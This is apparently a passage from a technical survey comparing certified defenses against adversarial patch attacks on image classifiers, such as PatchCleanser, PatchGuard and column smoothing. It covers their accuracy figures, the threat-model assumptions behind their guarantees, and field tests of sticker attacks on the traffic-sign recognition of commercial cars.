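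PatchGuard's certified accuracy is 18.9 percentage points higher than Clipped BagNet's, but Clipped BagNet had only ordinary training. When both networks are trained that way, the lead falls to 6.2 points, so the other 12.7 come from PatchGuard's extra training. On ImageNette, by contrast, most of PatchGuard's advantage came from masking. Xiang and colleagues did not give Clipped BagNet the extra training, so its 7.1% certified accuracy may be due more to its training than to clipping.

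Training with masks improves PatchCleanser less on ImageNet than on road signs, because a large vision transformer already classifies masked images well. Saha and colleagues gained 4.2 points on ImageNet by training on the most harmful masks, whereas Saxena and colleagues gained more than 50 points on road signs.

#### The proof

BagCert offers the clearest measure of how much a better proof raises certified accuracy, because Metzen and Yatsura applied two proofs to the same trained network. The condition that Levine and Feizi use for smoothing certified 18.9% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, while checking each patch position separately certified 22.9%. The choice of proof does not change the network's predictions, so clean accuracy was the same in both cases.

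PatchGuard's masking gives a similar but smaller gain when Xiang and colleagues apply it to column smoothing:

| Patch | Column smoothing, clean | With masking, clean | Column smoothing, certified | With masking, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.4% | 44.1% | 17.7% | 19.7% |
| 2% | 44.4% | 43.6% | 14.0% | 15.7% |
| 3% | 44.4% | 43.0% | 11.2% | 12.5% |

Masking changes the defense's output as well as the proof, which is why clean accuracy falls slightly.

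These gains are small compared with the gap between smoothing and PatchCleanser, which comes from how much of the image the network receives. A 19-pixel column contains about 8% of the image, while one of PatchCleanser's masks leaves about 92% visible. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, PatchCleanser with a ResNet certified 50.0% of images against patches covering 3% of the pixels, while column smoothing with the ViT-B transformer certified 34.3%. The choice of defense therefore mattered more here than using a transformer.

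### What the certified share can hide

Clipped BagNet and the original column smoothing have similar clean accuracies, but Clipped BagNet certifies only 14% of the images it labels correctly, compared with 32% for column smoothing.

A defense can certify a high share of the images it labels correctly and still protect few images. BagCert's share is 51% and PatchGuard's is 48%, but PatchGuard certifies more images because it labels more of them correctly. A classifier that recognized only the easiest photographs could have a high share and still certify too few images to be useful.

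Two settings of PatchCURE show the same problem more clearly. One uses square groups of tokens and masks after the last attention layer. It has 71.3% clean accuracy and certifies 46.8% of images, a share of 66%. The other uses vertical bands and masks before the first attention layer. It has 82.2% clean accuracy and certifies 47.8% of images, a share of 58%. The second setting has a lower share even though it is better on both measures that matter to a user, clean accuracy and certified accuracy.

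### Limits of the comparison

#### Figures measured by competitors

The Clipped BagNet row comes from Xiang and colleagues, who compared Clipped BagNet with their own defense. Salman and colleagues list the same accuracies, so their table does not independently confirm the results.

The original Clipped BagNet paper reports a clean accuracy of 62.0%, which is higher than the 56.5% of an undefended BagNet-17. Since clipping normally lowers accuracy, the paper probably used a network with a wider receptive field, such as BagNet-33. Clipped BagNet's advantage over column smoothing on clean images would then be almost 18 points instead of five. Its certified accuracy could be higher or lower, since a wider receptive field would also let a patch affect more features.

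Column smoothing has been easier to reproduce. Levine and Feizi measured 44.6% clean and 13.9% certified accuracy, and Xiang and colleagues measured 44.4% and 14.0%.

Lyu and colleagues say they evaluated all methods with the same models. That can't be literally true of Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, which need models with small receptive fields and would certify little or nothing with the ordinary ResNet and vision transformer used for CertMask. They also say they used each earlier defense's best reported configuration, which is more plausible for those two defenses.

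#### Test-set size

Levine and Feizi tested column smoothing on only 1,000 ImageNet images, so their certified accuracy of 13.9% has a 95% margin of error of about two points. The same setting certified 14.5% of the 1,000 images they used for validation. PatchCleanser's 68.2% against 1% patches was measured on 500 images and has a margin of about four points. With all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin is less than half a point.

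This uncertainty is too small to affect the comparison between PatchCleanser and column smoothing, but it could reverse a difference of one or two points. The margins also exclude variation between training runs. Saxena and colleagues trained each of their road-sign networks only once, and Salman and colleagues give a margin of error for their timings but not for their accuracies.

#### Image resolution

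The original column smoothing uses 299 by 299 pixel images, while most of the other defenses use 224 by 224. Metzen and Yatsura scaled the patch to match when they tested BagCert.

The networks still receive different amounts of detail. A 25-pixel column of the larger image and a 19-pixel column of the smaller one both show about 8% of the scene, but the first contains 76% more pixels. The retrained ResNet-50 did better despite having fewer pixels, so the difference in resolution probably doesn't explain its advantage.

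#### One model or several

The PatchGuard row combines the best results of three models, but a defender has to choose one. The model for 3% patches has 54.1% clean accuracy and certifies at least 19.7% of images at all three patch sizes. It still beats the original column smoothing at every size, but the retrained ResNet-50 certifies 22.8% against 1% patches. PatchGuard's tighter proof for smaller patches might close that gap.

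PatchCleanser and PatchCURE also need an upper limit on patch size in advance. This hardly affects PatchCleanser's ranking, because its certified accuracy is 46.1% even with masks built for 64-by-64 patches, compared with 43.8% for column smoothing with ViT-B against 1% patches.

PatchCURE's results depend heavily on the setting used. The two settings in the table are 17 points apart, and Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with a third setting, which had 53.4% certified accuracy. A claim to have beaten PatchCURE therefore means little unless it specifies PatchCURE's setting and speed.

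#### Timing

The times are harder to compare than the accuracies. Levine and Feizi needed 2.49 seconds of GPU time per ImageNet image for column smoothing, while Xiang and colleagues needed 0.39 seconds and Salman and colleagues 0.15. Much of this 17-fold difference probably comes from newer processors.

Salman and colleagues give identical times for the original and retrained versions of column smoothing, although the original labels 299 columns and the retrained version labels 224. They also give identical times for Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard. They probably timed each type of network once and left out the clipping and masking. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, BagNet-17 was 32 times faster than column smoothing, not 50.

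For the newer defenses, the slowdown relative to an undefended network is a better guide than seconds. Undefended vision transformers processed about 60 images per second in the PatchCleanser tests, 192 in the PatchCURE tests and almost 1,100 in those of Salman and colleagues. Compared with the undefended transformer in the same tests, the slowdowns were:

| Defense | Slowdown | Certified accuracy, 2% patches |
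|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 1% | 44.2% |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, every tenth column | 3.3 times | 36.9% |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, every column | 33 times | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser | 40 times | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, slowest setting | 96 times | 61.6% |

PatchCURE's fastest setting is faster than column smoothing with ViT-B and has higher clean and certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is about 18 points higher than that setting's, but it takes about 40 times as long to run as an undefended network. A defender who expects square patches and knows their maximum size therefore has little reason to use the older defenses on ImageNet, and mainly has to decide how much extra computing time the 18 points justify.

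## What a patch certificate assumes

PatchCleanser's 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet is guaranteed only against attacks that fit its threat model. Levine and Feizi's theorems, for example, cover every image that differs from the original only inside one square of m by m pixels, so they don't cover an attacker who adds a second sticker, prints a larger one or changes the lighting. They do cover patches that nobody could print, so the model is too broad in that respect.

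### One patch

An attacker who can put one sticker on a sign can usually put on two. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues used several black and white stickers. Zhao and Stamm photographed 90 signs altered this way to test their defense, which has no proof.

A second patch breaks PatchCleanser's proof at the first step, because one mask may not cover both patches. Zhou and colleagues explain that removing two patches can take two masks and the check that follows has to add another two, so the network must label the clean image correctly under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations to check instead of 666, and four masks can hide almost a third of the image. In their tests of MRCert, 38.7% of ImageNet images met the four-mask condition for 16-by-16 patches and 15.6% did for 32-by-32 patches. A defense of this kind could therefore certify roughly those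 shares against two patches.

MRCert doesn't certify images that appear to contain two patches. It tries to recover their labels but doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

For PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues suggest treating several patches as one region large enough to contain them all. The existing proof then applies, but the region can be much larger than the patches themselves. Two 16-by-16 stickers cover about 1% of a 224-pixel image. If their outer edges are 112 pixels apart in both directions, the smallest square around them covers 25%. PatchCleanser certified only 20.5% of ImageNet images against a square of that size, so using four masks looks better when the stickers are far apart. Xiang and colleagues report no certified accuracies for the single-region approach or for PatchGuard's other option, which removes each class's highest logits instead of a window.

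Column smoothing can handle two patches if the correct class has a larger lead in votes. When the columns are 19 pixels wide, two 32-by-32 patches can affect up to 100 of the 224 votes, so the correct class needs a lead of 200. If every column votes for one of two classes, at least 212 must vote for the correct one.

Xiang and colleagues studied a single patch because nobody had yet built a good certified defense against even one. This justifies the research but doesn't help a defender whose attacker can use several patches.

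### A known limit on size

A patch certificate covers patches up to a set size in pixels, but a sticker of fixed physical size takes up more pixels as the camera gets closer. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image taken from 20 meters away is 64 pixels wide at 10 meters and 112 pixels wide at 5.7 meters. With masks built for each size, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1%, 46.1% and 20.5% of ImageNet images, respectively. With masks built for the view from 20 meters, the certificate doesn't cover the sticker at any shorter distance. PatchGuard's fixed mask has the same limitation.

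No mask helps if the patch is large enough. A 192-by-192-pixel patch affects every local feature of BagNet-17, and Xiang and colleagues note that PatchGuard then does no better than guessing.

The best solution is to crop the image to the object before classifying it. As a car approaches a road sign, a sticker on the sign grows in the image in proportion to the sign, so its share of the cropped image stays about the same. The defender then only has to assume a limit on how much of the sign a sticker can cover. But cropping requires a detector, which an attacker can also target. Cropping doesn't help if a sticker much closer to the camera blocks the view of the sign.

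### Nothing else changes

The proofs compare two pictures that are identical outside the patch. Nobody can photograph such a pair, because the light and the camera's position change slightly between photographing a sign without a sticker and photographing it with one.

The clean picture is the one the camera would have taken at the same moment without the sticker, and the guarantee still holds if that picture meets the certificate's condition. The 62.1% share of pictures that meet it applies to photographs like those in ImageNet, and the share could be much lower in fog or at dusk.

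A sticker can also affect pixels outside its outline. Zhao and Stamm list lighting, curved surfaces, focus blur and sampling among the effects that digital simulations of physical attacks miss. Blur and resizing spread the sticker's colors slightly past its edges, and a defender can allow for this by certifying against a slightly larger patch. But a bright sticker may cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which changes pixels across the entire image.

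An attacker can deliberately void a patch certificate by slightly changing every pixel, because every masked copy or column then differs from the clean version. Such a change could come from interfering with how the camera forms the image, which the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022) distinguishes from altering an object.

A separate certificate against faint changes wouldn't rule out an attack that combines them with a patch. It would cover faint changes only on a picture without a patch, and the patch certificate covers a patch only on an otherwise unchanged picture. In principle, a defender could cover the combination by proving that no faint change alters the label of any of PatchCleanser's 666 masked copies. That would take 666 proofs per image, and existing methods for proving robustness to faint changes already reduce clean accuracy a great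 deal.

### Every placement and every pixel pattern

Certificates also cover attacks that are impossible in practice. A printer can't reproduce every color, and an attacker can't stick a patch to the sky. The camera's angle and distance also change how a patch looks, which can matter a lot. Shifting one of Karmon and colleagues' patches by a single pixel restored the original label.

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, propose a defense that benefits from these constraints. The defense takes crops from random locations in the image, classifies each one separately and outputs the most common label. Lin, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2023) describe the same approach in a Bosch patent, *Systems and methods with robust classifiers that defend against patch attacks*.

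As with block smoothing, the certificate assumes that a small patch appears in only some of the crops. For example, an 8-by-8 crop fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions, and a 5-by-5 patch overlaps at most 12 × 12 = 144 of them, or 23%. If at least 74% of all possible crops get the correct label, that label keeps a majority whatever the patch contains. The defense classifies only a random sample of crops, so its certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

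Lin and colleagues report that their defense has higher certified accuracy and classifies images faster than the best earlier defenses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found it particularly effective when the patch undergoes realistic affine transformations, which shift, rotate, stretch or slant it. Photographing a flat sticker from an angle distorts it in roughly this way.

Assuming such transformations is reasonable for a sticker in a real scene, but it narrows the guarantee. An attacker who can alter the digital image directly can avoid them. An attacker who prints the patch can prepare for them by optimizing it over many positions, angles and sizes, as Brown and colleagues did. The worst-case certificate is pessimistic, but it remains valid even if the defender has misjudged what the attacker can do.

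### One label per image

A street scene may contain a dog, a bicycle and several people, and a multi-label classifier should report all of them. An attacker can make it miss objects or report ones that aren't there. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defense, PatchCleanser, to each. The network scores every class each time it processes a masked copy of the image, so answering all the questions takes hardly more time than answering one.

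For each image, the defender counts the objects that are present and certified (TP), the objects that are present but not certified (FN), and the absent classes for which the answer "no" isn't certified (FP). This gives two guaranteed minimums:

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)

certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of objects present that the classifier reports.

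These minimums can be too low because they are calculated as if the attacker could exploit every weakness at once. Suppose none of the three classes in the street scene is certified. A patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, but only a patch near the top could hide the people. A single patch can't be in both places, so the classifier will report at least one of the three classes, and certified recall is 1/3 instead of zero. Jacob and colleagues call this location-aware certification. It finds the patch position where the most classes are vulnerable and counts only those classes as lost. It works only against a single patch, while the basic certificate also covers several patches if the underlying defense does.

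They tested PatchDEMUX with a vision transformer and patches covering about 2% of the image. The test sets were MS-COCO, with about 41,000 images and 80 classes, and PASCAL VOC, with about 5,000 images and 20 classes. The scores are average precision, which combines precision and recall over all the thresholds at which the network might report an object:

| Setting | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
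| No defense, clean images | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| PatchDEMUX, clean images | 85.3% | 92.6% |
| PatchDEMUX, certified | 44.9% | 56.0% |

On MS-COCO, location-aware certification accounts for 3.1 points of the certified score. The guarantee is much stronger for a system that reports only the objects it is surest of. Certified precision is 95.7% at a certified recall of 25%, but 26.4% at a recall of 75%. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between clean and certified scores to small objects, which a mask can easily hide. Certified average precision falls close to zero for patches covering 32% of the image.

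### Tests on commercial cars

Few real attackers have the white-box knowledge that certificates allow for, and field tests suggest that published attacks seldom work on commercial cars.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They couldn't see the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors and tested whether the stickers also worked on the cars. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed limit signs and one both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They ran each test three times in bright sunlight, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

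In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original tests of transfer to other models. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original test, but it fooled none of these four.

These results are good evidence that the attacks as published don't work on most cars, but weaker evidence that the cars are safe. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, although the researchers tested only four models, each from a different brand.

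#### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars store a sign in memory once they have recognized it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. Wang and colleagues estimate the overall success rates as

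hiding a sign: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Applying the hiding formula to outdoor tests of Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which had full access to the detector, reduced the attack's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6%. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but an attack that works in one stretch is probably more likely to work in the next, so the true rate for hiding may be higher.

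Memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and two attacks fooled a car that had memory. The attacks probably also failed because they transfer poorly to unfamiliar networks.

If a car with this kind of memory is guaranteed to recognize a stop sign in even one stretch, an attacker can't hide the sign, but an attacker may also need only one stretch to make the car see a false sign. The certified accuracy for single images is therefore not the chance that the car responds correctly to a sign.

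Cars also have to locate signs, and a classifier's certificate doesn't cover that. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same techniques apply to detectors and to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, but stresses that many problems are unsolved.

Some successful attacks alter more than a small patch. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that specially printed speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. The attackers controlled the whole face of the sign, so a mask large enough to cover their changes would also hide the sign.
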